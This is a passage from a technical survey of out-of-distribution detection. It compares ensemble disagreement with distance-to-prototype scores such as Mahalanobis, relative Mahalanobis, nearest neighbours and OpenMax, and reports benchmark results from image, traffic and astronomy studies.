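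Kirscher and colleagues compared five folds with a true five-member ensemble on pelvic, abdominal and eye images. Both outlined the structures about equally well. The true ensemble's confidence matched its accuracy better, with average calibration errors of 16.7%, 18.3% and 17.9%, against 19.3%, 19.6% and 19.9% for the folds. It was also slightly better at ranking the scans with poor outlines first, but the differences could be due to chance. The folds followed disagreement between human annotators more closely on two of the three datasets. None of these tests involved a new class, so the danger to rare diseases is inferred from how the folds work and still needs a direct test.

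### Disagreement in large and pretrained models

Most of the evidence above comes from networks that are small by current standards. Kirsch argued in 2024 that disagreement shrinks as networks grow, because a large network already behaves somewhat like an average of many smaller ones. If each member were an average of ten independent predictions, the variance between members would be a tenth of the variance between individual predictions. The members would then agree more on all inputs, including unknown ones.

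Developers also usually adapt one pretrained network instead of training large networks from scratch, so the members of an ensemble may share nearly all of what they have learned. Rubinstein and colleagues built their ordinary ensemble this way, by training only the last two layers of a large pretrained network five times. On average, the five members gave 1.05 different labels to a known image and 1.23 to an unknown image from OpenImages. A count of labels would separate the two groups poorly, since the members agree on most unknown images too. The experiment can't show whether the network's size or the shared layers caused this agreement.

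The ImageNet ensembles in the *probly* benchmark had a milder form of the same problem. All ten members started from the same pretrained weights and differed only through the randomness of further training. The CIFAR-10 members started from different random weights, and their ensemble's gain on near unknowns was 0.029, compared with 0.006 on ImageNet. The two datasets differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

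An experiment by Toure and Stephens isolates the effect of frozen layers more directly, though with Bayesian networks instead of ensembles. They replaced 10% to 50% of the training labels with random ones, which should make each prediction less certain without adding much disagreement between predictions. When they trained the whole network on CIFAR-10, mutual information, the measure of disagreement, changed by at most 0.04% for each 1% rise in the uncertainty of individual predictions. When they froze a pretrained network and trained only a new final part, it changed by 0.74% to 1.83%. In a system built that way, a high disagreement score may reflect wrong training labels instead of an unfamiliar input, and reviewers would receive many known cases that earlier annotators had labelled carelessly.

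## Distance to class prototypes as a sign of an unknown input

Distance to a prototype is a different kind of evidence from disagreement and needs only one network. The system stores a typical embedding for cats and another for dogs, then measures how far a new image's embedding is from each. An airplane's embedding can be closer to the cat prototype than to the dog prototype and still be far from the embedding of every cat in the training set.

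### From embeddings to a distance

The developer first runs every training example through the finished network and saves its embedding $f(x)$, usually the vector just before the logits. The average over the $N_c$ examples of class $c$ is that class's prototype:

$$\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} f(x_i)$$

For a new input, the system computes the embedding $z = f(x)$, measures its distance to every prototype, and takes the smallest distance as the novelty score:

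$$s(x) = \min_c\, d(z, \mu_c)$$

The nearest prototype can also supply the label. *Open-Set Vein Biometric Recognition with Deep Metric Learning* (2026) describes a system that identifies people by their veins. The system matches each new image to the enrolled person whose prototype is most similar, or rejects the image as unknown if that similarity is too low.

Most systems use one of three distances:

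$$d_{\text{Euclidean}}(z,\mu_c) = \sqrt{\sum_j (z_j-\mu_{c,j})^2}$$

$$d_{\text{cosine}}(z,\mu_c) = 1 - \frac{z^\top \mu_c}{\lVert z\rVert\,\lVert \mu_c\rVert}$$

$$d_{\text{Mahalanobis}}(z,\mu_c) = \sqrt{(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu_c)}$$

Euclidean distance treats all directions alike. Cosine distance compares the directions of the embedding and the prototype and ignores their lengths. With a prototype at (2, 0), the embedding (6, 0) has a cosine distance of 0 and a Euclidean distance of 4, while (2, 2) has a cosine distance of 0.29 and a Euclidean distance of 2.

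Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much known inputs normally vary in each direction. The covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records that variation. Suppose a prototype lies at the origin and the covariance is diag(4, 0.25), so the standard deviation is 2 in the first direction and 0.5 in the second. By Euclidean distance, the point (3, 0) is farther from the prototype than (0, 1.5), at 3 against 1.5. But (3, 0) is only 1.5 standard deviations away, while (0, 1.5) is 3 standard deviations away:

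$$\sqrt{\frac{3^2}{4}} = 1.5 \qquad \sqrt{\frac{1.5^2}{0.25}} = 3$$

Members of this class often differ from their prototype by 3 in the first direction but rarely by 1.5 in the second, so Mahalanobis distance gives the second point the higher novelty score.

This correction helps on some data and not on others. *RSAJEV* (2026) tested detectors on satellite images with some classes held out as unknown. On one dataset, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.915, which was 0.032 above cosine, and its miss rate at 5% false alarms was 13.6 percentage points lower. On a second dataset, its miss rate was 9.1 points lower. In *Open-Set Cattle Muzzle Identification* (2026), which recognises individual cattle from photographs of their muzzles, plain cosine was the best score or close to it at every threshold tested, even though it ignores embedding length, which averaged 22.7 for known animals and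 19.6 for unknown ones.

### OpenMax and the Weibull fit

OpenMax was an early way to add such distances to a deep network. It uses the whole vector of logits as the embedding. A photograph of a hammerhead shark produces a high logit for "hammerhead" and fairly high ones for other sharks and large fish, so the whole vector contains more information than the highest logit alone. Bendale and Boult averaged these vectors over the training images that the network classified correctly.

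Some classes vary more than others, so one distance limit for all of them would flag too many members of a varied class and too few unknown inputs near a uniform one. OpenMax therefore looks at how far the most unusual training examples of each class lie from their prototype. It takes the largest distances, 20 per class in the ImageNet experiment, and fits a Weibull distribution to them, a standard model for extreme values. The fitted curve turns a distance $d$ into an estimated probability that the input is an outlier for that class:

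$$F_c(d) = 1 - \exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{d-\tau_c}{\lambda_c}\right)^{\kappa_c}\right]$$

The fit determines the starting point $\tau_c$, the scale $\lambda_c$ and the shape $\kappa_c$. If these are 10, 4 and 2, a distance of 12 gives a probability of 0.22 and a distance of 16 gives 0.89.

OpenMax then moves that share of the class's logit to an extra class, "unknown", and applies softmax to the new list. Suppose the logits are 8 for "cat" and 1 for "dog", and, for simplicity, OpenMax corrects only "cat". At a distance of 12, it moves 1.8 to "unknown" and leaves 6.2 for "cat", so the probability of "cat" is still 98%. At a distance of 16, it moves 7.2 and leaves 0.8, so the probability of "unknown" is 99.6%. The full method corrects several of the highest-ranked classes, adjusting lower-ranked ones less. It rejects an input if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability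 is too low.

Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 50,000 known ImageNet images, 15,000 images from other classes, and 15,000 "fooling" images, artificial patterns built to produce a high score for one class. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of these 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold. It was particularly good at rejecting fooling images, because a pattern that raises the logit for "hammerhead" usually doesn't raise the logits for related sharks. An unfamiliar species of shark was harder to reject, since its logits could resemble a known shark's closely enough for OpenMax to accept it as that shark.

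OpenMax is now mainly of historical interest. In the cattle experiment, it trailed plain cosine by nearly eight percentage points at one threshold.

### A shared covariance for all classes

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the version of Mahalanobis distance that most later work starts from. They modelled each class as a Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud of embeddings around its prototype, and gave all the clouds the same shape:

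$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} \big(f(x_i)-\mu_c\big)\big(f(x_i)-\mu_c\big)^\top$$

Sharing one covariance lets every training example contribute to the estimate. It also has a mathematical justification, because if the classes are Gaussian clouds with the same covariance, the probability of each class given the embedding is a softmax over linear scores. This makes the assumption plausible for a network trained with softmax, though it doesn't prove that the network produces such clouds. Lee and colleagues supported the assumption by finding that choosing the class with the nearest prototype was about as accurate as the network's own softmax output.

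An input whose embedding lies far beyond those of actual cats can still get a softmax probability near 1 for "cat", but the embedding's distance from the cat prototype shows how unusual the input is. In a test with CIFAR-10 as the known data and images of house numbers as the unknown, the top softmax probability missed 68% of the house numbers when 5% of CIFAR-10 images were wrongly flagged as unknown. Mahalanobis distance missed 45% at the same false alarm rate.

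### Why near unknowns need a relative distance

House numbers are far unknowns for a CIFAR-10 network. Mahalanobis distance is much less reliable on near unknowns, and Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, worked out a reason. The squared distance is a sum over independent directions:

$$d^2_{\text{Mahalanobis}} = \sum_{j} \frac{l_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

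Here $l_j$ is the distance from the embedding to the prototype along direction $j$, and $\lambda_j$ is the variance of known inputs in that direction. Ren and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the unknown data. Unknown images had clearly larger distances in the 120 directions with the most variance. Known and unknown images had similar distances in all the other directions, which still made up a large part of the sum and obscured the difference.

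Their remedy is to fit one more Gaussian to all the training data together, ignoring the labels, and subtract the squared distance to it:

$$\text{relative distance} = \min_c\, d^2(z,\mu_c) - d_0^2(z)$$

A direction in which the classes have the same distribution contributes about equally to both terms, so its contributions cancel. Suppose two equally common classes have prototypes at (−5, 0) and (5, 0), and each class has a variance of 1 in both directions. The variance over all the data is then 26 in the first direction and 1 in the second. A known input at (5, 3) is unusual only in the second direction, which doesn't distinguish the classes. An unknown input at (2.5, 0) lies between the classes.

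| Input | Squared distance to nearest prototype | Squared distance to all data | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known, (5, 3) | 9 | 9.96 | −0.96 |
| Unknown, (2.5, 0) | 6.25 | 0.24 | 6.01 |

Plain Mahalanobis distance gives the known input the higher novelty score, and the relative distance puts them in the right order.

In the CIFAR-100 experiment, the relative distance raised the AUROC from 0.749 to 0.810, slightly above the 0.801 of the top softmax probability. With a pretrained language model that had received no further training on the task, it raised the AUROC for spotting user requests outside the supported list from 0.755 to 0.920. After further training on the task, plain Mahalanobis distance reached 0.979 and the relative version 0.976. Ren and colleagues suggest that this training removed most of the features that didn't separate the classes, leaving little for the subtraction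 to cancel.

### Classes that are not identical Gaussian clouds

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, applied a statistical test to the embeddings of each class and found that they did not fit the Gaussian model. Their method replaces the prototypes with the training examples. It scales every embedding to length 1 and uses the distance to the $k$-th nearest training embedding as the novelty score, with $k = 50$ for CIFAR-10. The embeddings of a class can then form any shape, including several separate clusters.

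On CIFAR-10, at a 5% false alarm rate, nearest neighbours missed an average of 29% of unknown images across five sets, and Mahalanobis distance missed 38%. Mahalanobis distance performed unevenly across the sets. It missed only 9% of house numbers, compared with 28% for nearest neighbours, but 84% of photographs of places, compared with 48% for nearest neighbours.

The nearest-neighbour method requires more storage than prototypes. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, each with an embedding of 512 numbers, the system has to keep about 26 million numbers, compared with about 270,000 for ten prototypes and one covariance matrix. Sun and colleagues point out that modern search software can find neighbours among billions of images in milliseconds, so storage is unlikely to determine the choice of method for a small system.

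Another option is to keep the Gaussian clouds but let their shapes differ. Linderman, Cowan and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection*, start from a statistical model in which any input may come from a class that nobody has seen before:

$$P(\text{class } k) \propto N_k\, p(x \mid \text{class } k) \qquad P(\text{new class}) \propto \alpha\, p(x)$$

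$N_k$ is the number of training examples in class $k$, $p(x)$ is the density of the input under a broad background distribution, and $\alpha$ sets the prior weight given to new classes. Suppose the only known class has 100 examples and $\alpha$ is 10. If the input has a density of 0.001 under that class and 0.01 under the background, the two terms are $100 \times 0.001$ and $10 \times 0.01$. Both equal 0.1, so the model gives a 50% chance that the input is new.

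Linderman and colleagues proved that when all classes share one covariance, this model's score is, under suitable conditions, nearly the same as the relative Mahalanobis distance. This result gives the relative distance a firmer basis and suggests how to generalise it. One version estimates a full covariance for each class and pulls the estimates toward the shared one where data are scarce. A simpler "coupled" version estimates only the variance in each direction and assumes that if a class varies more than average in one direction, it probably does in the others too. The table gives AUROCs from their tests.

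| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.884 | 0.918 | 0.803 | 0.789 | 0.758 | 0.863 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.854 | 0.902 | 0.589 | 0.693 | 0.790 | 0.926 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.898 | 0.924 | 0.802 | 0.830 | 0.800 | 0.926 |
| Bayesian, full covariance per class | 0.906 | 0.935 | 0.792 | 0.812 | 0.707 | 0.863 |
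| Bayesian, coupled variances | 0.883 | 0.907 | 0.781 | 0.793 | 0.810 | 0.907 |

Plain Mahalanobis distance was not much better than chance on near unknowns for CIFAR-100, and the relative version corrected most of this weakness. The Bayesian versions gained about 0.01 at best and lost much more in other cases. A full covariance per class did best on CIFAR-10 and worst on ImageNet, where an embedding of 768 numbers requires about 295,000 covariance entries per class but most classes have only 1,000 to 1,300 images. Relative Mahalanobis distance looks like the safer default because it was never far behind the best score in any column.

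*MahaVar* (2026) combines the usual distance to the nearest prototype with the variance of the input's distances to all prototypes. A known input tends to lie close to one prototype and far from the rest, so its distances vary a lot, while an unknown input may lie at a moderate distance from all of them. On ImageNet, averaged over three networks, MahaVar had the best AUROC and error rate of the methods compared.

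### Prototypes from several layers

The last layers of a network mostly keep information that helps distinguish the known classes. Earlier layers carry details of texture and shape, which may show that an image is unusual even if its final embedding looks ordinary. A system can compute a prototype and a distance at several layers, then take a weighted sum of the distances.

In 2018, Lee and colleagues measured the distance to class prototypes at every layer of a network. With a CIFAR-10 network and images of house numbers as the unknown inputs, using all layers reduced the miss rate at 5% false alarms from 45% to 9%. They also changed each image very slightly to bring it closer to the nearest prototype, then measured the distance again. Combining the two methods reduced the miss rate to 4%. A small classifier trained on validation examples set the weight given to each layer's distance, so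 the system needs suitable examples, although Lee and colleagues report that tuning on known data alone kept most of the benefit.

*TrustMix* (2026) found that in deeper networks, distances at intermediate layers gave a better signal than the last layer alone. It measures them after every block of a transformer, the architecture behind most current large models. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, combined an early and a late layer of a CIFAR-10 network and reports an average AUROC of 0.948, against 0.897 for nearest neighbours and 0.883 for a five-member ensemble scored by variance. The comparison is unfair to the other methods because Ray trained the detector's last stage on 5,000 images of house numbers, and one of the three test sets consisted of other images from that collection.

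### Results on current pretrained networks

Most of the earlier tests used networks trained from scratch on small images. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, compared the scores on a wide range of pretrained vision transformers, with ImageNet as the known data and five collections of unknown images. The table covers twelve networks. In their paper a higher score means a more familiar image, so FPR95 is most naturally read as the share of unknown images missed when 5% of known images are falsely flagged.

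| Score | Average miss rate | Lowest and highest, by network |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 52.7% | 44.8% to 58.1% |
| Largest logit | 53.0% | 29.8% to 65.9% |
| Nearest neighbours | 40.1% | 30.1% to 50.0% |
| Mahalanobis | 37.2% | 25.3% to 45.7% |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 37.2% | 26.9% to 44.9% |
| Mahalanobis, embeddings scaled to length 1 | 36.0% | 27.1% to 45.4% |
| Mahalanobis, scaling chosen for each network | 35.3% | 25.3% to 45.5% |

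All the distance scores clearly beat the top probability on average, but they still missed more than a third of the unknown images. Mahalanobis distance also did better than nearest neighbours here, the reverse of the 2022 result on CIFAR-10. Relative Mahalanobis distance did no better on average than the plain version, probably because all twelve networks had been trained further on ImageNet. In the wider study, it helped most with networks without this further training, which agrees with Ren and colleagues' results.

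The choice of network mattered more than the choice of distance. With Mahalanobis distance, one transformer trained only on ImageNet had a miss rate of 45.7%. The same type of network, first trained on a larger collection, had a miss rate of 35.7%, and a larger model trained that way had 25.3%. Accuracy on known images was a poor predictor of how well a network detected unknown ones, since networks more than ten percentage points apart in accuracy often detected them about equally well.

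The directions in the embedding that carry the useful signal also differ between studies. Ren and colleagues found it in the directions with the most variance, but Janiak and colleagues found a transformer that did best when they kept mainly the directions with the least. Discarding the low-variance directions as noise may therefore improve one detector and make another much worse.

Janiak and colleagues looked for a property of the known data that would predict these differences. They combined two measurements:

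- The local dimension $m$ estimates in how many independent directions the embeddings vary within a small neighbourhood. It uses the distances from each embedding to its 50 nearest neighbours.
- The slope $|s|$ describes how quickly the variance within classes falls off from the most variable direction to the least variable one.

Networks with a lower product $m|s|$ tended to detect unknown images better. An operator can compute the product without any unknown inputs, so it is a useful first check when choosing between pretrained networks, though its link to detection is a correlation over the networks tested.

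They used the same product to choose how to rescale the embeddings. The rule $z / \lVert z \rVert^{\beta}$ leaves an embedding unchanged if $\beta$ is 0 and gives it length 1 if $\beta$ is 1. With $\beta = 0.5$, an embedding of length 4 shrinks to length 2. Picking $\beta$ for each network from known data took almost no extra work and modestly reduced the average miss rate, from 37.2% to 35.3%.

### Unknown inputs that land near a prototype

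All of these scores fail if the network gives an unknown input nearly the same embedding as a known one, and no distance formula can separate two inputs whose embeddings coincide.

This can happen because, as Li and colleagues pointed out, a cat-dog classifier learns only the features that separate cats from dogs. In one of their tests, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance.

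Late in training, the loss of detail becomes extreme. The embeddings of each class shrink toward their prototype, and the prototypes settle at equal angles from one another, a pattern researchers call neural collapse. With $K$ classes, the prototypes then differ in only $K-1$ dimensions. If the only classes are cats and dogs, the two prototypes differ along a single line, even if the embedding has 512 numbers. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) attributes networks' failure to detect some unknown images with very simple structure to this compression. According to *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026), the collapse is especially severe when all the training data come from one narrow domain, as they might in a system trained on a single type of medical scan.

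When Ren and colleagues trained a network to classify DNA sequences, its accuracy on known classes rose from 82% to 86% between 50,000 and 500,000 training steps, while the AUROC of plain Mahalanobis distance fell from 0.662 to 0.531. The relative distance improved over the same period, so the embeddings must still have held information about novelty that the plain distance missed. A low AUROC is therefore not enough to show that a network has discarded the features needed to detect unknown inputs.

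Near unknowns may also share real features with a known class. *Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks* (2026) describes a system that identifies which program generated a recording of artificial speech. The system tended to mistake recordings from unfamiliar programs for those of a known program that works in a similar way. If it does flag such a recording, the reviewer can start from the known program with the nearest prototype, which is plausibly related to the unfamiliar one.

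People can also craft inputs to resemble a known class.

### Training that preserves distances

Some methods try to stop the network from discarding differences in the first place. They require that inputs that are far apart stay reasonably far apart in the embedding, and that small changes in the input don't cause huge jumps:

$$L_1 \lVert x - x' \rVert \;\le\; \lVert f(x) - f(x') \rVert \;\le\; L_2 \lVert x - x' \rVert$$

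The lower limit prevents an airplane and a cat from receiving the same embedding, and the upper limit keeps similar cats together.

DUQ, which van Amersfoort and colleagues introduced in 2020, learns a prototype for each class during training and scores a new input by its distance to the nearest prototype. A penalty in the training objective encourages the network to stay sensitive to changes in the input.

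SNGP, which another group published the same year, uses residual networks, in which each block adds a correction $g(x)$ to its input $x$. SNGP limits the weights so that the correction can't change too fast. If the correction differs between two inputs by at most half the distance between them, it can cancel at most half of that distance. Two inputs that start 10 apart are then at least 5 apart after one block and 2.5 after two. SNGP also replaces the ordinary output layer with one based on a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data.

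SNGP missed far fewer house numbers than ODIN in the test by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues, but the two methods differ in several ways, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of preserving distances. These methods are also limited because distance between raw images is a crude measure of difference in meaning. Two photographs of the same dog in bright and dim light may differ in more pixels than a dog and a fox in the same field. A network that preserved every such difference would put familiar objects in new lighting far from their prototypes, and reviewers would receive more false alarms.

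### Distance scores on encrypted traffic

In *The Split Protocol Decides the Result* (November 2026), Sharma, Saini and Behl compare the simple scores directly and then test why the distance scores do well. They trained a network to recognise which application produced a stream of encrypted internet traffic. The network can't read the content, so it uses the sizes, directions and timing of the packets. The training data did not include Microsoft Teams, the game Teamfight Tactics, or the game-streaming service GeForce Now.

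The test set contained 25,350 streams from known applications and 7,509 from the three unknown ones. All four scores used the same embeddings, so differences between them can't come from better training. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over 15 training runs with different random seeds.

| Score | AUROC | Miss rate at 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Top probability | 0.855 ± 0.058 | 0.56 ± 0.11 |
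| Energy | 0.896 ± 0.046 | 0.36 ± 0.12 |
| Cosine distance to nearest prototype | 0.929 ± 0.023 | 0.36 ± 0.12 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.935 ± 0.021 | 0.33 ± 0.10 |

Distance to a prototype missed fewer unknown streams than the top probability did. Sharma and colleagues put the reduction at roughly half, citing miss rates of 0.34 and 0.61 in their text, but over the 15 runs it was closer to a third. The two distances did not differ significantly.

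Energy needs no prototypes and had the same miss rate as cosine distance. At this threshold, the experiment supports replacing the top probability but gives little reason to prefer prototypes to energy. However, the distance scores' AUROC was higher on average and varied less from run to run. With only three unknown applications, a different choice could easily change how the scores rank.

Sharma and colleagues had expected the advantage to come from their training method, which included several metric learning terms that pull embeddings of the same class together and push different classes apart. Before testing this, they wrote down what result would prove them wrong. When they trained the network again without any of the metric learning terms, the AUROC of the prototype score rose from 0.919 to 0.949, and its miss rate fell from 0.34 to 0.25.

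To find out why, they measured how well five versions of the network separated the known classes, using the average cosine similarity between embeddings of the same class minus the average between embeddings of different classes. This measure had a correlation of −0.88 with the AUROC for unknown applications, so versions that separated the known classes better tended to be worse at detecting unknown ones.

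They explain this by the geometry of cosine distance, which depends only on direction, so all embeddings effectively lie on a sphere. Pushing the known classes apart spreads their prototypes over more of the sphere, which makes an unknown input more likely to land near one. Known classes that sit close together leave a larger empty region where an unknown input can land far from every prototype.

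The correlations are weak evidence for this because they rest on five data points. Their p-values were about 0.05 to 0.08, and the five versions differed in more than their geometry. The improvement after removing the metric-learning terms is more direct evidence, but it shows only that those terms made this system worse.

### Does separating the known classes help?

*Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion, that compact, well-separated classes generally improve detection because they overlap less with the embeddings of unknown inputs. Its method therefore strengthens neural collapse in the part of the network that detects unknown inputs.

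Sun and colleagues report the most striking results in favour of supervised contrastive learning, which pulls together images of the same class and pushes apart images of different classes. They trained one CIFAR-10 network this way and another in the usual way, then used nearest-neighbour distance to detect unknown images. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 5% of known images, the average share of unknown images missed was 29% for the ordinary network and 11% for the contrastive one. Some of this gain may come from longer training, since the contrastive network trained for 500 passes over the data and the ordinary one for 100. That is unlikely to explain all of it, because the miss rate fell on every set of unknown images.

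Ray's experiment again gave the opposite result. Adding a term that pulls each embedding toward the centre of its class raised accuracy on known images but lowered the average AUROC for detecting unknown ones from 0.948 to 0.937. The drop is small, and it was measured with the same detector that had already been exposed to some house numbers.

Part of the disagreement may come from treating two changes as one. Sharma and colleagues measured separation as the average similarity within classes minus the average similarity between them. Suppose these averages are 0.7 and 0.3, which gives a separation of 0.4. Tightening the classes until the similarity within them is 0.9 raises the separation to 0.6, and so does pushing the classes apart until the similarity between them is 0.1. The first change leaves more empty space around each class, which should help to detect unknown inputs, while the second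 moves the prototypes into space that was empty before.

That doesn't explain Ray's result, where tightening alone seems to have done harm, perhaps because it also removed features that would have set unknown inputs apart. In the networks Janiak and colleagues studied, tight classes mattered most when the embeddings varied in only a few local directions. When they varied in more, unknown inputs had more ways to differ from known ones, and looser classes did no harm.

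The evidence doesn't support a general rule for or against separating the classes. A developer can test whether separation helps on their own data by holding out a few known classes, training with and without the extra terms, and comparing how many examples of the held-out classes each version detects. Accuracy on the remaining classes can't replace this test, because in Ray's experiment accuracy and detection moved in opposite directions.

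### Adding a prototype for a new class

Prototypes make it easy to add a class after training. Lee and colleagues run the examples of the new class through the unchanged network, average their embeddings, and update the shared covariance. If the system has $C$ classes and the new class has covariance $\Sigma_{\text{new}}$, the update is

$$\Sigma \leftarrow \frac{C}{C+1}\,\Sigma + \frac{1}{C+1}\,\Sigma_{\text{new}}$$

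A softmax classifier would need further training to do the same.

A few examples may be enough for a usable prototype. Sharma and colleagues took a network trained on one collection of internet traffic and applied it to another, using the three types of application the collections shared. With the old prototypes, the average F1 score (a measure of accuracy that counts each class equally) was 0.25. New prototypes built from five labelled streams per class raised it to 0.68, and those built from a hundred raised it to 0.74. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from a single training run.

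The new prototype is useful only if the network's existing features distinguish the new class from the known ones. If an unfamiliar disease has the same embedding as a known one, their prototypes will coincide, and the developer will have to retrain the network.

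## How the two signals compare and how they are combined

Ensemble disagreement and prototype distance can give conflicting results for the same input. Disagreement indicates whether the training data was enough to determine the label, while distance indicates whether the input's features resemble those seen in training. If every network labels an airplane a cat, there is no disagreement to trigger a review, but the airplane's distance from the prototypes may still trigger one.

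### Reading the two scores together

A reviewer who sees both scores can make a better guess about what kind of input has arrived.

| Disagreement | Distance | Likely explanation | What a reviewer may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | An ordinary known input, or an unknown one that the networks can't tell from a known class | Neither score gives a reason to look |
| High | Low | Familiar features but a disputed label, as with an animal that could be either of two known species | Probably not a new class, but the label needs checking |
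| Low | High | Unfamiliar features that all the networks connect with the same class | The agreed label may be wrong, or a known class may look different, for example on a new scanner |
| High | High | Unfamiliar features and no settled label | The strongest case for a new class, though a spoiled image can look the same |

Sasli, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet*, interpret disagreement similarly for short-lived astronomical events, such as exploding stars. Their system, ASTRANet, uses six networks to sort each event into one of seven classes based on its spectrum, which records the event's brightness at each wavelength. They used 289 spectra from eleven rarer classes as the unknown inputs.

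Sasli and colleagues measure disagreement with mutual information, which had an AUROC of about 0.78 for these spectra. Their main detector combines 16 other scores, most of them computed from embeddings, and reached about 0.996. They therefore use mutual information only to interpret what the main detector flags. High disagreement suggests a new kind of event, and low disagreement suggests an event that all the networks mistake for the same known class.

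The networks disagreed about a gamma-ray burst, for example. Their average probabilities were 52% for a star torn apart by a black hole, 27% for an unusually bright supernova, and 15% for a cataclysmic variable, a pair of stars in which one pulls matter from the other. But all six networks labelled a blazar, a galaxy with a jet pointed toward Earth, as a cataclysmic variable, with an average probability of 93%. The blazar's embedding also lay within the usual radius of that class, so neither disagreement nor distance clearly indicated a problem. The main detector flagged it by combining several weak signals.

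The gap between 0.78 and 0.996 makes disagreement look weaker than it is, because the main detector was trained on examples of the rare classes, while mutual information was computed without them. In a stricter cross-validation, the main detector's AUROC was 0.947, and it caught 34% of the unknown spectra at a 1% false alarm rate. Training the networks further on rare spectra raised that share to 82%. Each detector was tested on spectra left out of its training data, but that data included other spectra from the same rare classes, so the 82% doesn't show how well it would detect an entirely new class.

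Simple averages of related scores make a fairer comparison because they aren't trained on rare spectra. Averaging six distance scores gave an AUROC of 0.882, and averaging four scores based on the classifier's confidence gave 0.718. Mutual information falls between them.

### Which scores win on near and far unknowns

Few experiments compare disagreement and distance on the same data. In Ray's CIFAR-10 experiment, nearest-neighbour distance did slightly better than the variance of a five-member ensemble. Larger benchmarks mostly compare distance with scores from a single network's logits.

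*OpenOOD* brought together 35 methods from several research fields, and Zhang and colleagues later tested nearly 40 on ImageNet. The best methods for CIFAR-10 in the original benchmark were not the best for CIFAR-100, so a ranking on one dataset does not reliably predict the ranking on another.

How well a system rejects unknown classes depends on the network as well as the score. Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, found that a classifier's accuracy on known classes was highly correlated with its ability to reject unknown ones, across architectures and training objectives. They improved the accuracy of an ordinary classifier, used its largest logit as the score, and achieved the best results of the time on several benchmarks. When they also improved the accuracy of the leading specialised method, the difference between the two methods was marginal.

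Accuracy predicts open-set performance less reliably among today's strongest networks. Li and colleagues compared 54 networks and found that AUROC rose almost linearly with ImageNet accuracy up to about 75%. Above that, AUROC varied more between networks and depended more on their pretraining data. Some of the best networks had trained on the larger image collection that the "unknown" test images came from, so those images were not really new to them.

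Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, varied the network, the training method and the score. They trained VGG-13, an older convolutional network, from scratch and fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer on four sets of known classes with small images. They used a separate model, CLIP, to sort collections of unknown images into near, middle and far by how closely they resembled the known ones. The table lists the scores that were often in the leading group, whose members did not differ significantly in a statistical test.

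| Task | VGG-13 | Pretrained transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Finding wrong labels on known images | Top probability and related scores | Top probability and related scores |
| Detecting near unknowns | Energy, largest logit, NNGuide | GradNorm, kernel PCA |
| Detecting middle and far unknowns | NNGuide, CTM, fDBD | GradNorm, kernel PCA |

CTM compares the direction of an embedding with the class prototypes, and fDBD measures the distance to the boundaries between classes. NNGuide adjusts the classifier's confidence according to how close the nearest training examples are. For VGG-13, logits worked well on near unknowns, and position in the embedding space became more useful as the unknowns grew less similar to the known classes.

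CTM did less well with the transformer, where the leading scores used gradients (GradNorm) or the error in reconstructing an embedding from its main patterns of variation (kernel PCA). Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier attribute the difference to neural collapse. VGG-13's embeddings were packed closely around their prototypes, especially with many classes, while the transformer's kept more of the structure from pretraining, so a prototype was a poorer summary of each class. Other distance scores can still work well on transformers, as Janiak and colleagues found when Mahalanobis distance clearly beat the top probability on such networks.

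The study used dropout at test time instead of deep ensembles. With 50 predictions per image, dropout improved the best results on a dataset with 200 classes but usually made them slightly worse on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes.

### The argument that these scores answer the wrong question

Li and colleagues argue that a better score cannot make up for a classifier that never learned to tell whether an input belongs to any known class. Distance measures only whether the features are unusual, and uncertainty measures only doubt about which known label to assign.

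A network trained to recognise airplanes, cats and trucks did so with 95% accuracy. When it was shown dogs, their embeddings overlapped almost entirely with the cats', so Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.537. Confidence can fail just as badly. A small network trained on cars and trucks labelled dogs as trucks about as confidently as it labelled real trucks.

To find out how much of the error comes from the embeddings themselves, Li and colleagues ran what they call an oracle test on four ImageNet networks:

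1. They collected embeddings of known images and of unknown images from one collection.
2. They trained a linear classifier, the oracle, to separate the two groups. A real detector can't do this, because it has no examples of the unknown inputs.
3. They measured the oracle's AUROC on embeddings that it had not seen, and counted any shortfall from 1 as error that no distance score could remove.

The oracle still couldn't clearly separate the groups on the harder collections. Mahalanobis distance did worse than the oracle, partly because it includes many directions that don't help. When Li and colleagues used the unknown images to choose how many directions to keep, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance rose by more than ten percentage points on average. But the 32 directions that worked best for unknown ImageNet classes made detection worse for textures and species photographs, so an operator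 can't choose the right directions without knowing which unknown inputs will arrive.

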